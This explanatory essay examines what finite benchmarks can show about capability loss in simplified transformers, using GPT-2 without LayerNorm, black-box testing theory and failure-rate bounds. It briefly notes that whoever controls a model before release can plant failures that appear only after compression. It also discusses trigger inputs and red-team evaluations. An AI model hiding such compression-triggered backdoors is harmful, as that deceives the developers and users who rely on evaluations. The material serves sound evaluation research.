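# Testing simplified AI models: what a finite test suite can and cannot show about lost capabilities

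## What is simplified, and what "no degradation" can mean

Architectural simplification means removing, approximating or shrinking part of a neural network so that it uses fewer computing resources or becomes easier to analyse. The term here includes pruning, which deletes weights or whole components, and quantization, which stores or computes the network's numbers with fewer bits. Developers usually judge the result by running the original and simplified models on the same benchmarks. If the scores barely change, they tend to report little or no degradation. How well the scores support that claim depends on which inputs the benchmarks contained and on what "no degradation" means.

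### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Every layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Each adds its output to the vector it started from. Training sets the model's weights, which the model then uses to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each input.

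Attention computes three further vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, converts the results into proportions with the softmax function, and averages the values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them. For GPT-2 XL, the cache holds 2 × 48 × 1,600 = 153,600 numbers per token.

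Before each of these steps the network normalizes the vector, which keeps training stable. The usual method in GPT-2-style models is layer normalization, or LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned adjustments. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The standard measure of error is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

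### Four kinds of change

*Removal* takes a part out. In *TrimBERT*, Sridhar, Sarah and Sundaresan (2022) removed every second feed-forward block from BERT, an older 110-million-parameter transformer used mostly for classifying text, and trained the smaller network from scratch. It had 82 million parameters and ran 1.27 times as fast on a graphics processor. Accuracy fell from 82.96% to 81.89% on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 91.62% to 89.33% on SST-2, a test of judging whether a film review is favourable. Removing every feed-forward block raised the speed-up to 1.72 times and lowered MNLI accuracy to 79.19%.

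*Approximation* replaces part of a model with something that needs less computation. Sridhar and colleagues also replaced softmax with a simpler rescaling. Linear attention replaces the comparison of all token pairs with a running summary of fixed size. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) replaces normalization with a fixed S-shaped function that acts on each number separately, and reports better results than with LayerNorm in image, speech and DNA models. A simplified model can evidently outperform the original on the tasks chosen for testing.

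*Restricted reach* keeps the attention mechanism but limits which tokens it can use. Under full attention, each token can use every earlier token. Sliding-window attention allows only a fixed number of recent ones, so the cache stops growing once the window is full. Attention that needs less compute or memory is useful at any model size, and MiniMax has tested it on very large models.

Quantization stores numbers at *lower precision*. A model with 1.5 billion weights fills about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits, where each stored weight can take only 16 different values. Developers also quantize the KV cache.

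Most of this work aims to make models cheaper and faster to run, though the gains can be modest. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, gradually removed the normalization inside the layers of small models during training and measured up to 1.18 times the throughput in text generation. Other researchers simplify a network to understand it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's output through what its individual components compute, and LayerNorm makes this harder because σ depends on every component's contribution at once. The main example in the rest of this section comes from this interpretability work.

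### Terms for the comparison

A *test suite* is the finite set of inputs, with scoring rules, used to compare the two models. Its inputs come from a population called the *test distribution*, such as encyclopedia articles or school mathematics problems. The *deployment distribution* is the population of inputs that the model receives in use. It usually differs from the test distribution, often in ways that nobody has recorded. A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a property, such as language, length or the presence of computer code.

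*Capability degradation* occurs when the simplified model does worse than its original on at least one task under at least one condition. The *robustness boundary* is the limit of the conditions under which the simplified model's performance stays within a stated tolerance of its original's. A model with sliding-window attention, for instance, might match its original on every text shorter than the window but lose track of facts just beyond it.

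"No degradation" can refer to three different claims. Here, L(x) is the original model's loss on an input x, and L′(x) is the simplified model's.

1. No difference was detected: on the test suite, the average of L′(x) − L(x) is too close to zero to distinguish from chance variation.
2. The difference is below a stated margin on this distribution: with some stated confidence, the average of L′(x) − L(x) over the whole test distribution is smaller than a tolerance δ, which the testers fixed beforehand.
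3. There is no difference anywhere: L′(x) is no greater than L(x) for any input x.

Whether a test detects a difference depends as much on the test as on the models. Twenty questions will miss almost any loss, and statistics can determine how many would be enough. A loss that goes undetected may still be larger than anyone would tolerate, while a large test can detect with great certainty a loss too small to matter. Average scores can't show that there is no difference on any input, and a single input on which the simplified model does worse refutes that claim.

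### GPT-2 without layer normalization

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from all four GPT-2 models after training. They replaced σ, the standard deviation that LayerNorm recomputes for every token, with a constant equal to its average over many tokens. The remaining operation is linear, so it can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

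Making the replacement everywhere at once ruins the model. Heimersheim (2024) tried this on the smallest GPT-2 in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, and the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, against a normal value of about 3. Baroni and colleagues therefore removed one normalization at a time and trained the model for a few steps after each removal so that the rest of the network could adjust. They first removed the normalizations in front of the feed-forward networks, then those feeding the queries and keys, then those feeding the values, and lastly the model's final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, they made the first removal at step 50 and the last at step 722 of an 800-step run, with roughly half a million tokens per step. They also added a training penalty that pushed σ towards the same value at every position in the text.

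The extra training also changes the model, so the experiment includes a control, a second copy of each model trained for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact. On held-out text from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for the extra training, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a loss of 2.505, lower than the original's 2.557. This would look like an improvement without the control, which reached 2.480. Removing LayerNorm therefore raised the loss by 0.025, which the paper's abstract reports as 0.03. This means that the probability given to the correct next token fell by about 2.5% on average (in the geometric mean), and further training did not close the gap.

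The team also measured loss on the Pile, a more varied text collection that includes a lot of source code, and on a filtered version of the Pile.

| Model | Filtered Pile, original | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, no LayerNorm | Full Pile, original | Full Pile, no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.845 | 2.885 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.516 | 2.658 |
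| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.532 | 2.750 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.444 | 130.220 |

Besides average loss, they examined calibration, and the models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) In GPT-2 XL it rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Part of the explanation is that removing LayerNorm disables a handful of "confidence neurons" in the last layer. In the original model, these neurons lengthen the vector without changing which token scores highest, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger σ and all the logits shrink together. Holding three of them at their average value changed the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium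 but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm, which still contains the neurons.

The results for interpretability were mixed. Direct logit attribution, a standard method, estimates how much a component contributes directly to the output. In GPT-2 Small, its average error was 49% of the size of the true effect, and removing LayerNorm reduced this error to zero. Attribution patching, another method, did not become more accurate.

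Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, more cautiously calls LayerNorm "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models". The later wording fits the evidence better. The original GPT-2 models do rely on LayerNorm, since their performance collapses if it is removed without retraining, and one of its functions was to make the confidence neurons work. The experiment shows that a modest amount of retraining produces a similar model that works without LayerNorm. In slides for the same conference, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list as open questions whether the removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models, and why the resulting models are overconfident.

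The team detected a difference in loss, so the evidence does not support the claim that none was detected. On 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile, GPT-2 XL's loss was 2.542 with LayerNorm (95% interval 2.534 to 2.550) and 2.568 without it (2.560 to 2.576). The intervals do not overlap, and the team reports that the rise is statistically significant.

The measurements do support a claim that degradation stays within a margin, but the reader has to choose the margin because the paper fixed none in advance. On the filtered Pile, all four models pass on their measured averages with a margin of 0.1, but only GPT-2 XL passes with 0.05. On the full Pile, only GPT-2 Small passes with 0.1. The choice of text matters about as much as the choice of margin. Measured against the control, GPT-2 Large lost 0.014 on OpenWebText and nine times as much, 0.127, on the full Pile from the same change.

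Whether a rise of 0.03 or 0.05 is small is a matter of judgement. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a rise of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small is what one would expect from a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, and a fifth of the parameters is not obviously negligible. Yet his version without LayerNorm scored 29.51% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the right ending for a passage, against 29.56% for the original and 30.01% for a control with the same extra training. Random guessing among the four endings gives 25%, so the original's score could fall by less than five points before reaching chance.

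The average loss of 130.22 in the bottom right cell of the table shows that GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm does differ from the original on some inputs. Three samples out of 10,000 cause this high average: a court opinion with a page-break character in it, a Go program and a C++ header file. In each of them the loss is ordinary at first, jumps at a particular character (a page break, a tab, a line break) and later climbs to thousands per token in the court opinion, hundreds of thousands in the Go program and more than a million in the C++ file. Elsewhere the model behaves much like the original, with a median loss of 1.09 compared with 1.01.

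Baroni and colleagues report that these samples contain tokens or token sequences absent from OpenWebText, the text on which the model had adapted to its new form. After noticing the high losses, they built the filtered Pile by dropping every sequence that contained a token missing from OpenWebText. This is a reasonable way to test the model on familiar kinds of text, but it also removes text that matters in use, because the most common missing token is the tab, which appears throughout source code. Tabs alone cannot explain the high losses, though, since only three of the 10,000 test samples failed and many more presumably contained tabs, which occur 4.26 million times in a million samples of the Pile.

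### Where a fixed divisor could stop matching

The arithmetic of the substitution shows one way a model could pass every test on familiar text and still behave differently elsewhere. Without its learned adjustments, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, −3), which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, into (1, −1). Dividing by a fixed 3 gives the same result, so no test on vectors with this mean and standard deviation could distinguish the two operations.

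Multiplying the activations by ten gives the vector (30, −30), with a standard deviation of 30. LayerNorm still returns (1, −1), but the fixed division returns (10, −10). Because LayerNorm cancels any scale, the substitute matches it only over the activation scales to which it was fitted.

The effect on the loss can be large at the end of the network. Suppose the two numbers are the logits for two possible next tokens. With (1, −1), the first token gets a probability of 88%, and if the second one comes instead, the loss is 2.1. With (10, −10), the loss for the same mistake is 20, and with (100, −100) it is 200. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that without a final normalization, once the correct token is ahead, each step of training can lower the loss just by making the last vector longer. They keep the final normalization in their default setup for that reason.

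A constant works as well as it does because activation scales in GPT-2 are mostly steady. Heimersheim notes that σ varies little from token to token, except at the first position and at the marker that separates documents, where it is much larger. He used a separate constant for those cases until late in the training. The network also adapts to the constant. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector rises from about 500 to 3,600 within the stack, while in the version without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500 in every layer. Retraining brought the activations for the retraining text into the range where the fixed divisor is right.

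The two-number example identifies a possible boundary, at activation scales outside the fitted range, but it is not an observed failure of these models. The runaway losses on the Pile were observed, but Baroni and colleagues do not trace them to activation scale. Losses in the millions require enormous logits, and with fixed output weights that means an enormous final vector, but the growth in scale could have either caused the failure or resulted from it. The team's post, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, attributes the breakdowns during training to a mismatch between the frozen σ and the actual one. For the finished model's poor results on those few Pile samples, it lists the missing LayerNorm, the disabled confidence neurons and the removal procedure itself as possible causes, without choosing between them.

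## Why passing a finite test does not exclude failures elsewhere

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had ordinary losses on OpenWebText and on the filtered Pile. Nobody could have predicted its three runaway losses on the full Pile from those scores alone, because a model without the fault could have produced exactly the same scores. The same problem arises with every finite test suite:

1. Let T be a finite test suite, and let u be a possible input that T leaves out. Such an input exists whenever there are more possible inputs than tests.
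2. Let A be a simplified model that does as well as its original on every input in T and also on u.
3. Let B be a simplified model that gives the same outputs as A on every input except u, where it does worse than the original.
4. A and B give the same outputs on every test, so they get the same scores under any rule that scores outputs.
5. Anyone who judges by the scores alone must therefore reach the same verdict on both models. If that verdict is "no degradation anywhere", it is wrong about B.

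A simplified model can pass every test in a finite suite and still fail on an untested input. Adding that input to the suite does not help, because the same argument applies to another untested input. The argument also does not require such a failure to be likely. A large enough network can represent an exception at a single input, and the test scores do not rule this out. Ruling it out requires other information, such as how the developers made the simplified model.

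The argument applies only to the claim that there is no difference on any input, not to claims about an average. If scores have a maximum and u is rare, B's failure on u barely changes the average over the test distribution. A random sample can show, with stated confidence, that this average stays within a margin.

### What a test can confirm and what it can refute

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, trace his reasoning to the number of possible inputs, which is far too large to test them all. They add that a black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs, and that a system may respond differently the next time it gets the same input. A tester who has seen a system answer 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 therefore cannot rule out that it could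 give any answer to any input, even after infinitely many tests.

Torabi Dashti and Basin distinguish obligations from prohibitions. An obligation requires a system to show some behaviour, so a single observation can verify it. Their example is a magic 8-ball that must be able to answer "ask again later". A prohibition requires a system never to show some behaviour, so one observation can refute it, but no number of observations can verify it.

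"No degradation on any input" is a claim about every input, so testing only some of them cannot verify it. But one success is enough to verify that a model can find a name that appeared 50,000 tokens earlier, provided the model could not have guessed the name. Passing a benchmark therefore shows that the simplified model can still do the tasks it completed, at least some of the time.

Testers usually avoid the problem of changing answers by assuming that the system is deterministic. This is reasonable for a neural network, because with the same weights, software and hardware, the logits for a given text should be the same apart from small rounding differences, and the only random step is sampling the next token. But testers know this from how the software works, and black-box tests cannot establish it, because determinism is itself a prohibition (the system must never give two different answers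 to one input).

In *About Instruction Sequence Testing*, Bergstra (2012) objects that Dijkstra's slogan makes sense only for knowledge that is certain. The probability that a fault is absent is one minus the probability that it is present, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. He adds that a failed test doesn't give certainty either, since the fault may lie in some other part of the system. For instance, a low benchmark score may come from a mistake in the scoring script.

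Bergstra is right that a passed test is evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the test was to reveal the fault. Suppose a developer thinks it 50% likely that a change has damaged a model's arithmetic, and the suite would reveal such damage nine times out of ten. After a pass, the probability of damage falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If the developer has the same 50% worry about the model's Welsh, and the suite contains no Welsh or anything that depends on the same skills, the probability stays at 50% after a pass.

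A small test can also expose a specific loss conclusively. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that if a model cannot distinguish two inputs that need different answers, it must fail at least one of them, so testing both exposes the loss. For example, two long texts might be identical except for a password given at the start. If a model uses sliding-window attention and the password lies beyond the combined reach of its layers, the model must give the same answer to both texts and will get at least one wrong. Passing both shows only that the model can distinguish these two texts, since, as Mahran notes, a pass covers only the cases within the scope of the test.

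### Assumptions that extend a result beyond the tests

The simplest way to defeat the five-step argument is to test every input, which is practical for some individual parts of a network. The S-shaped function that can replace normalization acts on one number at a time, and a 16-bit number can take only 65,536 values. A developer who wants a version of that function that needs less compute can compare it with the original on every value. If both versions are deterministic, the comparison is complete, although it doesn't show how any remaining differences affect the rest of the network.

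Testing a whole language model on every possible input is infeasible. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257 one-token inputs, about 2.5 billion two-token inputs and about 127 trillion three-token inputs. There are roughly 10^4,814 inputs of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length GPT-2 accepts.

Finite tests can cover infinitely many inputs if the tester knows a limit on how much the system can remember. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states. For each input symbol, it emits an output symbol and moves to a next state, which may be the same one. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (Bonifacio and Moura, 2015) studies suites that are complete up to m states, meaning they expose every machine with at most m states that differs from the specification.

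Their example is a machine with two states. In the starting state, the input 0 produces a 1 and leaves the machine in that state, while the input 1 produces a 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, the input 0 produces a 0 and leaves the machine there. The specification does not allow the input 1 in this state. The suite has only two tests, 0000 and 100, with correct outputs 1111 and 100.

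These two tests are enough for any machine with two states. The test 0000 shows that in its starting state, the machine answers 0 with 1 and stays in that state. In the test 100, the machine answers both zeros with 0. Since it has only two states, it must be in the other one both times. It therefore stayed there after the first zero, and it will do the same after every later one.

A machine with four states can pass both tests and still be wrong. Its extra states let it count the zeros after the initial 1, so it outputs 0 correctly for the first two and 1 for the third. For the input 1000, it outputs 1001 instead of 1000. Bonifacio and Moura prove that every finite suite fails in this way if the machines are allowed to be large enough. For this suite, their general formula gives a limit of (3 + 1) × 2 = 8 states, where 3 is the length of the test 100 and 2 is the number of states in the specification.

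The fixed-size summary in linear attention has a limited number of states at finite precision, but far too many for this method to test completely. A summary of just 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each allows up to 2^16,000 states. A complete suite would have to try every move between the states that the specification can reach, since an untested move could give the wrong output without making the machine any larger.

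Torabi Dashti and Basin mention uniformity and regularity as assumptions that let testers generalize from a few inputs to many. Under uniformity, if a system works on one input in a group, it works on all of them. Under regularity, a system that works on every input up to a certain size also works on larger ones. Sliding-window attention is an obvious reason to doubt regularity in a simplified model, because the restriction has no effect on texts shorter than the window.

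Smoothness makes the assumption quantitative. Let d(x) be the difference between the two models at input x, for instance the absolute difference between their losses. Suppose that d cannot change faster than a known rate K:

|d(x) − d(y)| ≤ K × distance(x, y)

K is a Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that the difference is at most e at every tested point, and that every input in the range of interest lies within a distance r of some tested point. The distance r is the covering radius of the tests. For any input x, let t be the nearest test. Then

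d(x) ≤ d(t) + |d(x) − d(t)| ≤ e + Kr.

If e is 0.01, K is 2 and r is 0.05, the difference is at most 0.11 everywhere in that range, including at untested inputs.

The fixed divisor that replaced LayerNorm is an example. For a vector (a, −a) with positive a, LayerNorm without its learned adjustments returns 1 as the first number, while division by a fixed 3 returns a/3. The difference is |1 − a/3|, so K is 1/3. Tests at a = 2, 3 and 4 give differences of 1/3, 0 and 1/3. Every value between 2 and 4 is within 1/2 of a test, so the bound there is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. At a = 30, the nearest test is 26 away, and the bound grows to 1/3 + 26/3 = 9, which is also the actual difference. With a correct K, the method shows that the difference could be large for inputs far from the tests.

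The main obstacle is the number of tests required. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into cells of side 0.1, and placing one test at the centre of each cell, takes 10 billion tests. The corners of each cell are still 0.16 away from its centre. To put every point in the cube within 0.05 of a test, the grid needs 32 cells along each side, or about 1.1 quadrillion tests. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the vector for a single token in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions.

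Testers also have to get K from something other than the test results, because an estimate based on differences between neighbouring tests will miss a spike that lies between them. They can calculate a safe value from the weights by multiplying limits for the individual layers, but it may be too large to be useful. If each of 48 layers could at most double a difference, the product would be about 281 trillion. Rounding activations creates another difficulty, since two nearly equal values on either side of a rounding threshold end up a full step apart. For text, it is also not obvious which inputs are close, because "now" and "not" differ by one letter but have different meanings.

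### When use differs from the tests

Suppose that 95% of the inputs in use resemble the tests, and that the simplified model fails on 0.1% of those, where a failure means doing worse than the original by more than the tolerance. The remaining 5% are of a kind that the suite did not include, such as source code with tabs in it. If the model fails on all of them, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.095%,

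or about 5.1%. If it never fails on them, the rate is 0.095%. The test results are compatible with both figures and everything in between.

More tests of the same kind would hardly lower the worst-case failure rate. If they showed that the model fails on 0.01% of familiar inputs instead of 0.1%, the worst case would fall only from 5.095% to 5.0095%. A rough test of the missing 5% of inputs would help much more. If the model failed on 2% of those, and still on 0.1% of familiar inputs, the estimated failure rate in overall use would be just under 0.2%.

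*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) generalizes this calculation using the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If this distance is 5%, the failure rates under the two distributions differ by at most five percentage points. The distance is hard to know because developers often have no good record of how people use a model.

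The calculation also depends on failure rates having a maximum of 100%. Cross-entropy loss has no maximum, which is why three sequences could distort the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm on the full Pile. When a measure is unbounded, even a tiny share of unfamiliar inputs can change the average by a large amount.

### How wrong a black-box estimate can be

Srivastava also proves lower bounds on the error of anyone who estimates a model's performance in use from black-box tests. He compares two models that behave identically except on a "trigger" set of inputs, where one of them does worse. The triggers need not be deliberate. One of his examples is a self-driving car that developers tested almost entirely in dry weather and sold to someone who lives where it snows. The result uses these quantities:

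- m is the number of tests.
- ε is the highest probability that a random test input is a trigger.
- δ is the lowest probability that a random input in use is a trigger.
- ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the average losses on ordinary inputs and on triggers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.
- L is the gap |ℓ₁ − ℓ₀|.

The tester draws inputs at random from the test distribution, sees only the outputs and has no samples from actual use. Srivastava shows that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error of the tester's estimate of the average loss in use is at least

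(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

This reasoning extends the five-step argument. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m tests is a trigger. The two models then produce identical results, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. But their true average losses in use differ by at least δL, so the estimate's errors for the two models add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2. This gives a lower bound of (δL/2) × (1 − ε)^m on the average error. The published proof is correct, but its bound is half as large because it first converts the estimate into a yes-or-no decision.

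Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and 5% of inputs in use. Suppose also that the worse model always fails on triggers and that neither model fails on other inputs. After 1,000 tests, the published bound on the error is 1.1 percentage points and the sharper one is 2.3. After 100,000 tests, both are practically zero because the suite almost certainly includes a trigger. For triggers that make up one in 1,000 test inputs, Srivastava calculates that 2,996 random tests give a 95% chance of including one. If the test distribution contains no triggers, ε is zero and more tests never lower the bound.

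The theorem describes the worst case, and Srivastava says it does not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The proof also assumes that the two models agree exactly outside the trigger set, which fits simplified models poorly because retraining or rounding changes nearly every output a little. These small changes might reveal where the larger ones are.

A second theorem covers a tester who chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Srivastava picks the trigger set at random, so that every input has probability ε of being a trigger. The resulting bound is (εL/4) × (1 − mε). It contains ε instead of δ because triggers chosen this way are, on average, no more common in use than in testing.

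The proof requires the tested inputs to make up only a small share of actual use, but the theorem omits this condition. If people only gave the model ten different inputs and the tester tried all ten, the error would be zero, but with ε at 1% and L at 1, the formula gives a minimum error of about 0.2 percentage points. The condition is easy to meet for open-ended text but not for a model with a short list of fixed commands.

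Inspecting the inside of a model can reveal differences that tests miss, because two models with identical test results can still have different weights or code. Torabi Dashti and Basin make the same point about ordinary software, where analysing the source code can show that a behaviour is absent. Anyone can work out how far back information can travel in sliding-window attention by reading its code, without running any tests. The fixed divisor's formula likewise shows that it fails at (30, −30).

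Srivastava tries to calculate how much this access helps. He considers a tester with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state and flags likely triggers, and concludes that a number of samples proportional to 18/(γ²ε_R²) is enough. Here γ measures the probe's accuracy and ε_R is the error the tester will accept. The constant 18 is unreliable because the correction for the probe's mistakes fails when triggers are rare.

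Suppose 1% of inputs are triggers, the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and a probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and ordinary inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, the probe flags 9 triggers and 99 ordinary inputs, so the average loss on the flagged inputs is 9/108, or 0.083. Srivastava's correction should recover the true loss on triggers, which is 1, but it gives 0.094.

This tester also receives samples from actual use, which the black-box testers do not. Someone with enough of those samples and a way to score the outputs could average the scores instead of using a probe. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of seeing inside the model.

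Access to the code does not settle every question either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who may read a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. Suppose the program searches for a solution to a puzzle and performs the action if it finds one. The program is safe only if the puzzle has no solution, and no general method can confirm this for every puzzle. Running the program can reveal a violation but cannot rule out a later one.

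A time limit makes the question answerable, but a checker that is always correct must run for nearly the full limit on some programs. One pass through a transformer always ends after a fixed number of operations, so the difficulty for a single pass is the amount of computation the check takes. Pérez-Acle also finds, in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, that the hard cases are adversarial constructions rather than typical programs.

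### Is this only the problem of induction?

One could object that this is just the general problem of induction. No finite set of observations proves a claim about unobserved cases, whether the claim is about bridges, medicines or neural networks. The same is true of the original model, which nobody has tested on every input. If the argument applies equally to every simplified model, it seems to give developers no reason to treat one differently from another.

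The objection is correct about the logic, and demanding certainty from a benchmark would be unreasonable. But people do rely on bridges, and they do so because they know something about steel and loads that connects the cases they have tested to the ones they haven't. The useful question about a simplified model is what plays that role, and how well it is supported for the particular change. The answers differ a great deal:

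| Change | What has to hold on untested inputs | How well supported it is |
|---|---|---|
| Merging a linear step into the neighbouring weights | Ordinary algebra, with small rounding errors | Very well: the algebra covers every input |
| Replacing LayerNorm's σ with a constant | Activation scales stay close to those in the retraining text | Partly: developers can measure the scales in use, but unfamiliar text may change them |
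| Limiting attention to a window | The answer does not depend on text beyond the layers' combined reach | False by design for some tasks |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | Rounding errors do not build up on rare kinds of input | Mostly by measurement, since guaranteed limits for deep networks tend to be too loose to help |

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 involved both of the first two changes. If the finished model passes a benchmark, that supports both steps on the tested text. On other text, the merging needs almost no further evidence, but how well the constant works still depends on the activation scales.

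Years of use may have shown that the original model handles Welsh, tabs and long contracts, but this is evidence about the simplified model only to the extent that the two behave alike on such inputs, which is still in question. A developer who has kept the original's inputs can at least run the simplified model on them.

Support for any of these assumptions also depends on who made the model. Someone who controls a model before its release can plant failures that appear only after compression. A developer who compresses a model from an untrusted source therefore has less reason to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

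## What a benchmark comparison can show statistically

No finite test suite can show that a simplified model matches its original on every input. But if testers draw the items at random from some population, they can use the results to put a statistical upper bound on how often the simplified model does worse than the original on that population, or on how much worse it does on average. The easiest case to analyse is a test in which the simplified model does no worse than the original on any item.

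### No failures in n tests

Suppose the simplified model fails on a fraction q of the population, where a failure means getting an item wrong that the original gets right. The probability of seeing no failures among n randomly chosen items is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that would make this outcome only 5% likely:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

q ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 items without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Srivastava's figure of 2,996 tests for triggers that make up one in 1,000 inputs comes from the same equation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons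 who report doing an operation more than 30 times without it ever going wrong.

The bound is a cautious upper limit, so it is a poor estimate of the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in further calculations can backfire. Suppose the original model makes no mistakes on 300 questions, which gives a bound of 1%, and the simplified model makes 15 mistakes on 3,000 questions, a rate of 0.5%. Anyone who took the 1% as the original's error rate would conclude that simplification had halved it.

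Retesting causes another problem. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To show with 99% confidence that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000, its owner needed 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, or 6,636 with exactly one. Software that only just misses this target still has about a 1% chance of passing the failure-free test, so an owner who repeats the test often enough will eventually get a pass. Developers do something similar when they compress a model with many settings and keep whichever version passes. If 20 versions all fail on one input in 1,000, and each is tested on 3,000 fresh items, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures.

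For very rare failures, the required number of tests is impractically large. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as flight controls, with a target failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running continuously, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the target, the rule of three requires three times as much running without a failure, or about 3.4 million years on one copy.

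Butler and Finelli found one exception, for software that receives inputs rarely in use but that testers can run quickly. If the software receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of the 1.14 million years. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because developers can run thousands of items at once. But bounding the failure rate at one in a billion answers would still take 3 billion items, each with a reliable way to score the answer.

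### Which failure rates a clean result bears on

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The paper concerns red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful outputs, but the arithmetic applies to any kind of failure. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is some value u or that it is half of u. A clean result on n independent items multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

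[(1 − u) / (1 − u/2)]^n.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result, obtained with a fixed testing budget, can shift the odds in favour of the lower rate. The table uses 520 items, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Rates compared | Shift in the odds after 520 clean items | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Clean items needed for a tenfold shift |
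|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 times | 99.5% | 460,514 |

A test of 520 items with no failures is strong evidence about failures that affect one input in 100, but nearly worthless for failures that affect one in 10,000. Even with 100,000 items, a result with no failures can double the odds in favor of the lower of two failure rates only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

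The size of the shift depends on which hypotheses are compared. If the alternative to a 1% failure rate is no failures at all, 520 clean items shift the odds by a factor of 186 instead of 13.7. For a 0.1% failure rate, the factor rises only from 1.3 to 1.7, so the conclusion about rare failures still holds.

Kaur also reports that at a 1% rate, a clean result on 520 items provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges, because a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 items. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that a clean result would outweigh a failure that was evidence against the lower rate.

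### Comparing two models item by item

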